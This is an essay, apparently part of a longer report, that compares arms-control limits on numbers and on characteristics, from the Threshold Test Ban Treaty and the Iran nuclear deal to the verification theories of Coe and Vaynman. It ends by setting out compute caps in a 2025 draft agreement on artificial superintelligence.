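A type ban depends on a definition, and the parties to the ABM Treaty spent years arguing about theirs. A performance threshold replaces the definition with a number. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. The two sides agreed on the unit but argued about measurement, because the Americans had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions with instruments far outside the Soviet Union. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 restricted research before any weapon existed, by limiting which centrifuges Iranian engineers could test, how many at once and for how many years.

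### A threshold with the number left blank

An attempt at a complete test ban had already failed over underground explosions. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over on-site inspections. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. An article in War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. They failed to agree, and that year's Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

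The 150-kiloton figure was a political choice too. *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) recounts that both governments wanted an agreement partly to strengthen détente. Their delegations left the threshold blank in the treaty for Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev to fill in at their Moscow summit. The two leaders signed the treaty on 3 July 1974.

A 150-kiloton explosion is more than eleven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union had both conducted many larger tests in the 1960s, and the treaty prevented them from testing new warheads above 150 kilotons. It did not stop them from developing new types of warhead below that limit.

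A companion treaty in 1976 covered nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, so that neither side could present an oversized weapons test as a civilian project. It applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each explosion and capped a group fired together at a total of 1,500 kilotons. The two countries did not ratify either treaty for many years, but each announced in 1976 that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime.

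Weapon designers also cannot predict a yield exactly, so a test planned for 145 kilotons might come out at 155. The Soviets suggested, and both sides agreed, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This tolerance did not address the observer's error in measuring the yield, which caused far more trouble than the tester's error in predicting it.

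### Estimating yield from a seismic wave

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure the height of a particular wave on their recordings and correct it for distance and for local conditions at the station. The result is the magnitude, m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = a + b log Y, and therefore Y = 10^((m − a)/b)

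The constants a and b have to be estimated from explosions of known size. American seismologists could do this for the Nevada test site because the government had declassified the yields of enough tests there (Evernden and Marsh 1987). They had no such data for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

The constant a differs between the two sites because of the rock beneath them. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, perhaps partly molten rock deep below it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, and transmits seismic waves well. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, puts the difference at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without correcting for this would greatly overestimate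 its yield.

The US government kept its own constants secret, but b = 0.8 is a reasonable value for illustration. An error of 0.4 in magnitude then changes the inferred yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2. Smaller errors also matter a good deal:

| Magnitude too high by | Yield too high by a factor of | A 150-kiloton test would appear to be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 200 kilotons |
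| 0.2 | 1.78 | 267 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 2.37 | 356 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 3.16 | 474 kilotons |

Seismologists could estimate the correction without visiting Semipalatinsk. The magnitudes came from P waves, which pass deep through the Earth and so through the hot zone under Nevada. Surface waves largely bypass that zone. Among explosions that produced surface waves of equal size, the American ones produced weaker P waves than the Soviet ones, as one would expect if the rock under Nevada were absorbing them. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity in the western United States also pointed to hot rock. Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the US government to make a larger correction, and it did so several times over about a decade.

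### The charge of Soviet cheating

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimated yields above the limit.

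Critics of the treaty had a better argument than the raw count. Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* calls any correction for the rock at a test site an educated guess, but adds that explosions in the same area share the same error, so analysts can compare them very accurately. Most of the suspicious tests came from one area, Shagan River, where the largest explosions grew markedly about two years after the signing. If the largest Soviet tests had already reached the 150-kiloton limit before then, the later ones must have exceeded it.

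That conclusion is conditional, because comparing explosions can show that the later ones were larger, but not how large either group was without a reliable value for *a*. The Soviet Union might have started below the limit and worked up to it. Tests at the site had also followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and some seismologists suspected that Moscow had moved its biggest tests there from Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic.

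The American seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35. P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding surface waves where possible lowered the highest estimate to 161 and the average to 150. A correction of 0.25, with b at 0.8, would have raised every P-wave estimate by a third, for an average of about 200. A disagreement over a tenth of a magnitude unit could therefore determine whether the Soviet Union looked compliant or plainly in breach.

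This kind of error is systematic, so it pushes every estimate in the same direction. Random error, which pushes some estimates up and others down, is much less of a problem for verification. Seismologists describe random error with a factor of uncertainty. If the factor is 2, the true yield lies between half and double the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. Combining independent methods reduces the factor. For example, three methods with a factor of 2 each give a combined factor of about 1.5.

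Even with no systematic error, about half of all honest tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit, so an observer who treats every such reading as a violation will repeatedly accuse an honest state. But a state that cheats cannot safely exploit random error either, because it cannot know in advance whether the error will raise or lower the reading. Suppose the uncertainty factor is 1.5 and the observer reacts only to readings above 225 kilotons. About one in forty honest tests at the limit would produce such a reading. A state that actually tested at 225 kilotons would have a 50% chance of being caught each time, and a 97% chance of being caught at least once in five tests (1 − 0.5⁵).

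Statistical studies of the full set of Soviet tests, including one by the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The charge of violation looks weak on the evidence available by 1988. The critics were right that the correction was uncertain, but that was as much a reason to doubt the accusation as to doubt the treaty.

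### Foreign instruments at the test site

The treaty already contained a partial remedy. Its original protocol required each side to hand over data on the geology of its test sites and on some explosions, including their yields. The other side could use this data to calibrate its instruments. But the protocol would apply only after ratification, and the Senate was unwilling to approve the treaty, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Many experts doubted that the data would have settled the matter, because the treaty gave no independent way to check the stated yields.

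The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one holding the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder at the surface measures how fast the working part shortens. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the crew can calculate the yield from the speed after allowing for the type of rock.

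CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismology could match this once the Soviet test site was calibrated, and suggested using CORRTEX only for a few calibration tests. Seismometers could monitor all tests, whereas CORRTEX required foreign crews at every test it measured and could not detect secret ones.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other take such measurements next to one explosion at its own test site. Seismologists later used P waves to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion, on 14 September, at 112 kilotons. They put the difference between the two sites at 0.35 magnitude units for explosions between 100 and 150 kilotons. Sykes and colleagues had used the same correction to conclude that the largest Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

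In June 1990 the two governments agreed on new protocols that provided for CORRTEX-type measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection of those above 35 kilotons, in addition to seismic monitoring. These measures were much more intrusive than a few calibration tests. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after it was signed, according to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). By then there were few tests left to measure, as the Soviet Union had conducted its last that October and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

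The level of the threshold did much to make the treaty workable. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, describes a 150-kiloton explosion as easy to detect and to tell from an earthquake, and only the estimate of its yield as contentious. Far lower limits would have been harder to monitor, because a state can muffle an explosion below about 10 kilotons by setting it off in a large cavity dug into salt. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned against placing a threshold just below the yields at which particularly important tests could occur. A small excess would then bring a large advantage, so a measurement error that might otherwise be tolerable would become a serious weakness. A cap on AI test scores would face the same problem.

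### Uranium and centrifuges in the Iran deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that it had breached its treaty obligations. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Iran would restrict its programme and admit inspectors, and the others would lift sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231*.

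The deal was mainly about enrichment. Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, in every 140. Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas to separate out the heavier atoms. At 3.67% enrichment, one atom in 27 is uranium-235, which is enough for power-reactor fuel. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

Most of the separation takes place at the low end. To go from 140 atoms to 27 while keeping the one that matters, a plant has to remove 113 atoms, but going on to weapons grade means removing only about 26 more. A limit on the level of enrichment would therefore have been weak alone, since a large stock at 3.67% is already most of the way to a bomb. The deal combined it with limits on numbers, whose details are in *Annex I* to the agreement:

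| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type (IR-1) | 10 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium hexafluoride | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Place of enrichment | Natanz only | 15 years |

The 300 kilograms of gas would have contained about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of it as roughly what a first bomb requires, so Iran could not have made one from its permitted stock alone. Before the deal, Iran held about 7.6 tons of the gas. The deal also capped centrifuges at 6,104, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, including 1,044 at the underground Fordow site, where Iran was not allowed to enrich uranium.

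Iran kept the surplus centrifuges in storage at Natanz, partly as spares for broken machines. Like the warheads New START left in storage, they were a reserve that could shorten a breakout.

### Limits on what engineers could test

More advanced centrifuges separate uranium faster, so a country that masters them needs fewer machines and a smaller building to hide them in. Iran was developing several. The main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the deal's formal title, restricted this work for eight years and then allowed "gradual evolution". *Annex I* set out which types Iran could test with uranium and on what scale:

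| Centrifuge | Tests with uranium |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | A single machine and a group of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | A single machine |
| IR-6 and IR-8 | Single machines and small to medium groups; up to 30 machines from eight and a half years |
| IR-2m, IR-6s and IR-7 | None |

Iran could also spin as many as two machines of each advanced type without uranium. It had to finish testing the groups of 164 IR-2m and 164 IR-4 centrifuges already at its pilot plant and put them in storage.

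Engineers can use a single centrifuge to test whether a rotor survives at high speed. But an enrichment plant feeds gas through long chains of centrifuges, called cascades, and engineers have to operate a cascade to learn how its machines behave together. Restricting the number of machines in a group therefore slowed this learning.

Testing centrifuges also produces enriched uranium, which could have added to the stockpile. When Iran tested the IR-6 and IR-8, it had to recombine the enriched and depleted gas through welded pipes. Engineers could measure how well the machines separated the uranium, but nobody could withdraw the enriched uranium.

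Under the deal, Iran could continue to design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities, but for ten years it needed approval from a commission of the parties before building a prototype for mechanical tests. The drafters seem to have drawn the line at the point where research first needed hardware that an inspector could find. For weapons research, the deal went further and banned computer modeling of nuclear explosions, although it gave inspectors no specific means of finding such a model on a computer.

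### How inspectors checked the limits

Inspectors could count the centrifuges and measure the uranium directly. The deal gave them daily access to Natanz on request, instruments that continuously monitored enrichment levels, and electronic seals that sent a signal when somebody opened them. Iran had to sell any enriched uranium above 300 kilograms abroad in exchange for natural uranium, or dilute it to the natural level.

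Checking the research limits also meant tracking equipment. For fifteen years, Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only at the pilot plant at Natanz, and without uranium only there or at a research centre in Tehran. For twenty years, the IAEA could count and number the rotor tubes and bellows, the hardest centrifuge parts to make, and monitor the machines that produced them. To run a large secret experiment, Iran would have had to make these parts elsewhere unnoticed and get uranium while inspectors tracked its ore concentrate for twenty-five years.

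Undeclared sites were harder to inspect, because the IAEA had to explain its suspicions and ask for access. If it and Iran could not settle the matter within 14 days, the parties to the deal had 7 days to advise on a solution, by a vote of five out of eight if necessary, and Iran had 3 more to carry it out. A delay of 24 days would be too short to hide a hall full of centrifuges, but it might be long enough to remove a few computers or a small test rig.

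The IAEA confirmed that Iran complied with the deal at first. The deal's limits on research were verifiable when the research needed centrifuges and uranium, but much less so otherwise.

### What Iran kept after the limits failed

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Trump administration objected that the deal was too weak on the nuclear programme and did not cover Iran's ballistic missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran complied until 2019, then began to exceed the limits. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and operating full cascades of the advanced centrifuges that the deal had limited to small tests. Enriching natural uranium to 60% removes more than 99% of the unwanted atoms that must be removed to reach weapons grade.

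Iran could still have reversed some of these steps. Under a new agreement, it could have sent the uranium abroad and put the centrifuges back into storage, and inspectors could have confirmed both. But its engineers now had experience running large cascades of advanced centrifuges and enriching to 60%, and no agreement can remove that experience. If Iran breaks out, it will need less time for trial and error than it would have needed in 2015, even with the same stock of uranium and the same number of centrifuges.

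The engineers' experience also made it harder to return to the deal on its original terms. The United States could lift its sanctions again and, at least formally, restore what Iran had lost. Iran could give up its extra uranium but not the results of its experiments, so the same limits on stocks and machines would have given less warning than before.

The research limits would have relaxed even if everyone had stayed in the deal. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), a Washington group that studies nuclear proliferation, examined Iran's unpublished long-term enrichment plan, which provided for more and better centrifuges from the ninth year to the thirteenth. The institute estimated that the time Iran needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb would fall to four months by the thirteenth year. Supporters could reply that several years of delay were worth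 having and a further agreement might have followed.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. That August Britain, France and Germany started a procedure for restoring UN sanctions that any of the deal's original parties could use without a veto by the others. The sanctions returned in late September, about three weeks before the resolution containing the procedure was due to expire. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Bombing can destroy centrifuges faster than a treaty can remove them, but the surviving engineers still know how to build and run more.

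## Which kind of limit could be verified, and which lasted

The Iran deal limited how many centrifuges Iran could run and also which types its engineers could test, and both limits failed together after the United States left. Most arms agreements have mixed the two kinds of limit in this way, so it is fairer to compare individual limits than whole treaties:

| Limit | Unit | How the parties checked | Main evasion or substitution | In force | Why it ended |
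|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds: warships on the Great Lakes (Rush-Bagot) | Ships, tons, guns | By eye | Forts on land | Since 1817 | Still in force |
| Number: capital-ship totals (Washington, London) | Tons per navy | Spies, press, declared data | Cruisers | 1923–36 | Japan withdrew |
| Characteristic: warship size and gun calibre (same treaties) | Tons and inches per ship | The same | False tonnages, hulls ready for larger guns | 1923–36, partly renewed until 1939 | Japan stayed out, then war |
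| Number: missile launchers (SALT I) | Silos and submarine tubes | Satellites | More warheads per missile | 1972–77 | Term ran out |
| Number: warheads (START I) | Warheads attributed to each type | Satellites, telemetry, inspectors | Bombers that counted as less than their load | 1994–2009 | Term ran out |
| Number: deployed warheads (New START) | Warheads on missiles, one per bomber | Satellites, and inspectors until 2020 | Warheads in storage | 2011–26 | Term ran out after Russia suspended it |
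| Characteristic: missile defences (ABM Treaty) | Basing, radar siting, test conditions | Satellites | A radar passed off as a space tracker | 1972–2002 | United States wanted a larger defence |
| Characteristic: ground-launched missiles (INF) | Range | Satellites, and inspectors until 2001 | Tests under an exemption | 1988–2019 | United States left over a Russian violation |
| Characteristic: underground tests (Threshold Test Ban) | Kilotons per test | Seismometers, later instruments on site | New designs below the limit | Since 1990, observed from 1976 | Still in force |
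| Both kinds: Iranian enrichment | Machines, kilograms, percentages | Inspectors, seals, monitors | Permitted research on better machines | 2016–18 in full | United States left, then Iran exceeded the limits |

The limits on characteristics lasted longer than the limits on numbers, mostly because their drafters intended them to. The ABM and INF limits each lasted about thirty years, compared with fifteen for each of the two START ceilings and five for SALT I. The drafters set expiry dates for all three ceilings but not for the two bans.

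The usual argument about verification favours limits on numbers over limits on characteristics. It has three premises, each of which holds in some cases and fails in others: numbers are easier to observe than characteristics, a party that can observe a weapon can verify a limit on it, and verified limits last.

### What an outsider can see

Battleships and missile silos fit the first premise well, but gun calibres do not. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1932 British Admiralty memorandum that called inspection "clearly unnecessary" for both the number of ships and a characteristic, the size of their guns. The Admiralty was less sure about tonnage, expecting to notice a large excess but miss a small one.

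Some numbers are very hard to observe. New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile but not those in storage. Between the world wars, governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none, partly because a peacetime count of soldiers or warplanes would have meant little. Conscription gave a country trained men it could call up within weeks, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The American delegation at the 1921–22 Washington conference accepted from the outset that limits on land forces would be difficult, if not impossible.

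A treaty can also count the wrong thing. In *The Limits of Arm Control*, a Heritage Foundation paper hostile to the SALT agreements, Asman (1983) objected that they counted launchers but not missiles outside the silos. He noted that American crews had fired Minuteman missiles from crude canisters on open pads, with the controls in the back of a jeep. He offered no proof that the Soviet Union had a hidden force of this kind, but a satellite count of silos could not have ruled one out.

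How easily an outsider can see an object depends mainly on its size, how long it takes to build and whether it moves. A limit on numbers is easy to check for battleships but hard for armoured vehicles, for which the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe needed on-site inspections.

### From seeing a weapon to verifying a limit

The second premise fails when both sides can see an object and still disagree about what it is for. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Each could track the other's spacecraft, but a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless.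 In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could in principle settle such questions but risked revealing too much about other American space systems.

Coe and Vaynman built a general theory on this conflict between checking and secrecy. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

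The first requirement can be written as an inequality. If we leave out the discounting of future benefits, the state that might cheat will comply when

(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ pG − k

p is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and d is the chance that monitoring detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves the two parties, which caps the reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains from being armed instead of being caught and punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

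Suppose that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and p, the chance of quick success, is 10%. Monitoring then has to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If p doubles to 20% with the other values unchanged, monitoring has to catch at least 87.5%. The second requirement sets a maximum on openness. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access for monitoring to catch 60% of unfinished attempts, a deal is possible when p is 10% but not when it is 20%.

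Surprisingly, the model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring good enough. In the model, fear of cheating prevents agreement only when adequate monitoring would also reveal information that is dangerous to share.

The model also complicates the case for total bans. Each sighting of a weapon is more informative under a ban, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of zero requires closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, because the first few hidden weapons change the balance of power much more when the other side has none.

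Their historical evidence includes states that resisted inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. Britain opposed them between the wars because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were. The Admiralty admitted that some were dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons and also guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

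The INF negotiations show how drafters can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and anywhere, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. The later proposal gave inspectors continuous access to only one production site, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' secrecy protected incompetence more than military strength.

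The trade-off became milder partly because Soviet politicians changed their minds about it. This is also a problem for the theory, because an analyst in 1983 could hardly have measured how severe the trade-off was and used that to predict the 1987 treaty. The theory is better at explaining why a state refused inspections than at forecasting when it will accept them.

### Technologies that resist verification

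Vaynman and Volpe tried to predict from the technology itself how hard a limit would be to verify without exposing secrets. They consider distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Low distinguishability means that inspectors must look more closely, and high integration means that a close look reveals more secrets about other things.

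They applied this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 cases:

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: many agreements, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
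| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | 6 cases, including nuclear material: some agreements, narrow or with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and space technology since 1970: one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with serious verification problems |

They call the bottom-right group a "dead zone" for arms control. Arms control is easier for nuclear material because, although the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb fuel, inspecting it reveals little about a country's tanks or ships. West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its reactors, but it also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

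The two theories explain SALT I differently. An attempt to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that satellites had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, and that the obstacle was the use of the same boosters and launch sites for both space missions and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and distinct, and the missiles had moved into silos. Because satellites improved in the same few years that missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets, it is impossible to determine from these two negotiations which change mattered more.

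The table is suggestive, but one of its groups has only two cases, and the same researchers proposed the categories and assigned the technologies to them. They concede that sometimes an agreement is missing only because there was little interest in one.

Both theories imply that negotiators should look for whatever feature of a weapon is easiest to check without exposing other secrets. That feature could be a quantity, a range or a test, so the distinction between numbers and characteristics has no special importance in either theory. Negotiators can also create such a feature, as they did in SALT II by requiring bombers with cruise missiles to look different from those without them.

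### Do verified limits last?

The Rush-Bagot Agreement is the clearest evidence against the third premise. It has been in force for 209 years without an inspectorate. Jacobson calls it an exceptional achievement, made more impressive by its durability, at a time when negotiated disarmament had otherwise achieved very little. It limited both numbers and characteristics, so its survival does not show that either kind of limit lasts longer.

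Geography made the agreement easy to check. In 1817 falls and rapids kept seagoing warships out of the upper lakes, so a party that wanted a larger fleet there had to build it on the shore, where the other side could watch. But the agreement probably lasted mainly because Britain, and later Canada, stayed at peace with the United States, and its survival may have been more a result of that peace than a cause of it. Both parties broke its terms at times, and neither treated a breach as a reason to start a new arms race.

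The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poison gas, has also lasted without routine inspections. Countries can notice a gas attack without inspectors. Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the protocol on the condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that this kind of reciprocity matters more to compliance than whether an agreement is legally binding.

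Verified agreements, however, have often ended early. Iran accepted some of the most intrusive inspections on record, and the United States withdrew from the deal while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. INF inspectors watched the destruction of every declared missile, but the treaty still collapsed over a new missile.

Detecting a violation also does not by itself stop it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a treaty's long life can be a sign of weakness. Some cases fit this argument. Britain said nothing to Italy about the overweight *Gorizia*, and the United States spent years complaining about Russia's 9M729 missile before leaving the INF Treaty.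 The Krasnoyarsk radar is a counterexample, since American pressure persuaded Moscow to dismantle it.

A larger set of agreements exists at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used its database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

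- verified compliance, where an independent body has rights of access
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism follows
- no oversight at all

The last group was the largest, at nearly 40% of the agreements. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

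These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026. The 40% with no oversight is a share of agreements, not of regulated weapons as a heading in the article states, and an agreement may cover anything from one weapon to a whole arsenal. Wan and colleagues also list SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although each side checked compliance with its own satellites. The START inspectors were not independent either, since they worked for the other party. The published figures do not separate limits on numbers from limits on characteristics, or show whether verified agreements outlived the rest. They do show that states often agree to limits without any means of checking them, and that new agreements with strong verification became rare after the 1990s.

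Wan and colleagues attribute the earlier boom to mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, a period they think has ended. This partly conflicts with an analysis in War on the Rocks, which found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make rivals more willing to agree. The Soviet reversal on inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev fits that explanation at least as well as one based on trust.

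### Where the competition goes

Critics of arms control often say that a limit on one dimension only moves competition to another. Some of the vocabulary for this argument comes from *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958), which distinguishes quantitative races, in which states expand the forces they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace those forces with new and more effective kinds. Huntington held that every race begins as quantitative and tends to become qualitative wherever the technology allows.

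His main example is the naval race between France and Britain from 1841 to about 1865. France could not match the British in sailing ships, so it turned to steam. By 1858 each navy had 29 steam-powered ships of the line, although Britain still led 35 to 10 in sailing ones. France then turned to ironclads, and in May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction to Britain's seven. By 1866 Britain had 19 and France 13, close to the old ratio of three to two. New technology had helped the weaker navy for a few years, until the richer one caught up.

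A ceiling on numbers could encourage the same behaviour, and Asman says SALT I did. He quotes an American negotiator, William Van Cleave, who testified that the agreement had not only allowed but encouraged improvements to Soviet missiles. But if Huntington is right, the arms race would probably have turned to quality anyway. The United States was already deploying missiles with multiple warheads when it signed.

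The cruisers of the 1920s are better evidence, because the American ones averaged exactly 10,000 tons, the treaty's maximum, and there is no other obvious reason for that size. Navies shifted from building larger cruisers to building more of them, the reverse of the substitution Huntington described. The substitution was incomplete, given what the navies saved on battleships.

Huntington also claimed that quantitative races are more likely than qualitative ones to end in war. If he was right, substitution would be partly welcome, because a ceiling that pushed rivals from numbers towards quality would make them safer. An editor's table in the 1987 reprint of his essay, based on judgments by Charles Fairbanks and others, allows a rough check. Of the twelve races that had finished, four of the six purely quantitative ones ended in war, compared with one of the other six.

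The sample is weaker than it looks because four of the five races that ended in war led to the same one, the Second World War. The editor suggests that the causation may also run the other way, since a government that expects to fight soon needs more of the weapons it already has, while one that expects years of peace has time for research. Huntington also wrote before missiles carried multiple warheads, a qualitative improvement that made a first strike more tempting. A shift from numbers to quality is safe only if the improvements do not give an advantage to the side that strikes first.

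### How far these cases can support a rule

Ten limits are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not independent. The same two governments negotiated most of the nuclear ones, START I reused the methods of SALT II, and START II failed because the ABM Treaty ended. Lamberth and Scharre describe arms control as path dependent, because new regulations often build on earlier successes.

Selection is a more serious problem. If states sign only the limits they can check safely, a list of signed treaties will make verification look easier than it is. The comparison also needs to include failed proposals, which covered both kinds of limit. The missile freeze proposed in 1964 and the interwar proposals for armies and air forces would largely have limited numbers, while the proposed bans on MIRVs and anti-satellite weapons would have limited characteristics.

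States also give up weapons more easily when they do not much want them, and Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of limited military value. Most countries have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow some uses. This may be partly because states are more likely to accept a complete ban on a weapon they can do without.

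Several of the limits ended for political reasons, whatever their design. Huntington and Burns both trace the end of the 1922 naval balance to a change in who controlled Japan. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, argues more broadly that experts who treat arms control as a technical matter of adjusting weapon numbers and characteristics neglect the leading countries' relations with each other and their basic assumptions about world politics.

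The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the London conference of 1935–36, where largely the same governments considered both kinds of limit for the same ships. After Japan left, the remaining governments kept the limits on the size of individual ships but dropped the limits on fleet totals, which, unlike the size limits, ranked the countries. With Japan outside the agreement, even the size limits did not last long.

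## Compute caps as numerical limits

Like the interwar naval limits, compute caps can apply to single units or to totals. A developer may face a limit on each training run, on all its chips together, or on the share of its compute that goes to one purpose. Each has a fairly close relative among the treaties:

| Cap | Closest treaty limit | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per training run | 150 kilotons per underground test; 35,000 tons per battleship | The number of runs |
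| Total chips | Ceilings on missile launchers | How well developers use each chip |
| Share of compute for one purpose | At most 16% of a navy's destroyer tonnage in ships above 1,500 tons (London, 1930) | Growth in the total |

Only the cap on total chips is a plain quantitative limit, and researchers' most detailed proposals rely on the other two.

### The draft agreement of 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the institute that the United States and China would sign first. It rests on four thresholds:

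| Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 10^22 operations in a training run | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, monitoring |
| 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the agreement | Ban |
| 10^24 operations in any training run | Ban |
| Chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in one cluster | The chips must move to a declared, monitored facility |

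The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The lower ban on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't stop people from using the published models, but it might stop people from improving those models much.

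The main ban's threshold is below the amount of compute developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and to leave a margin for better methods. They would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training.

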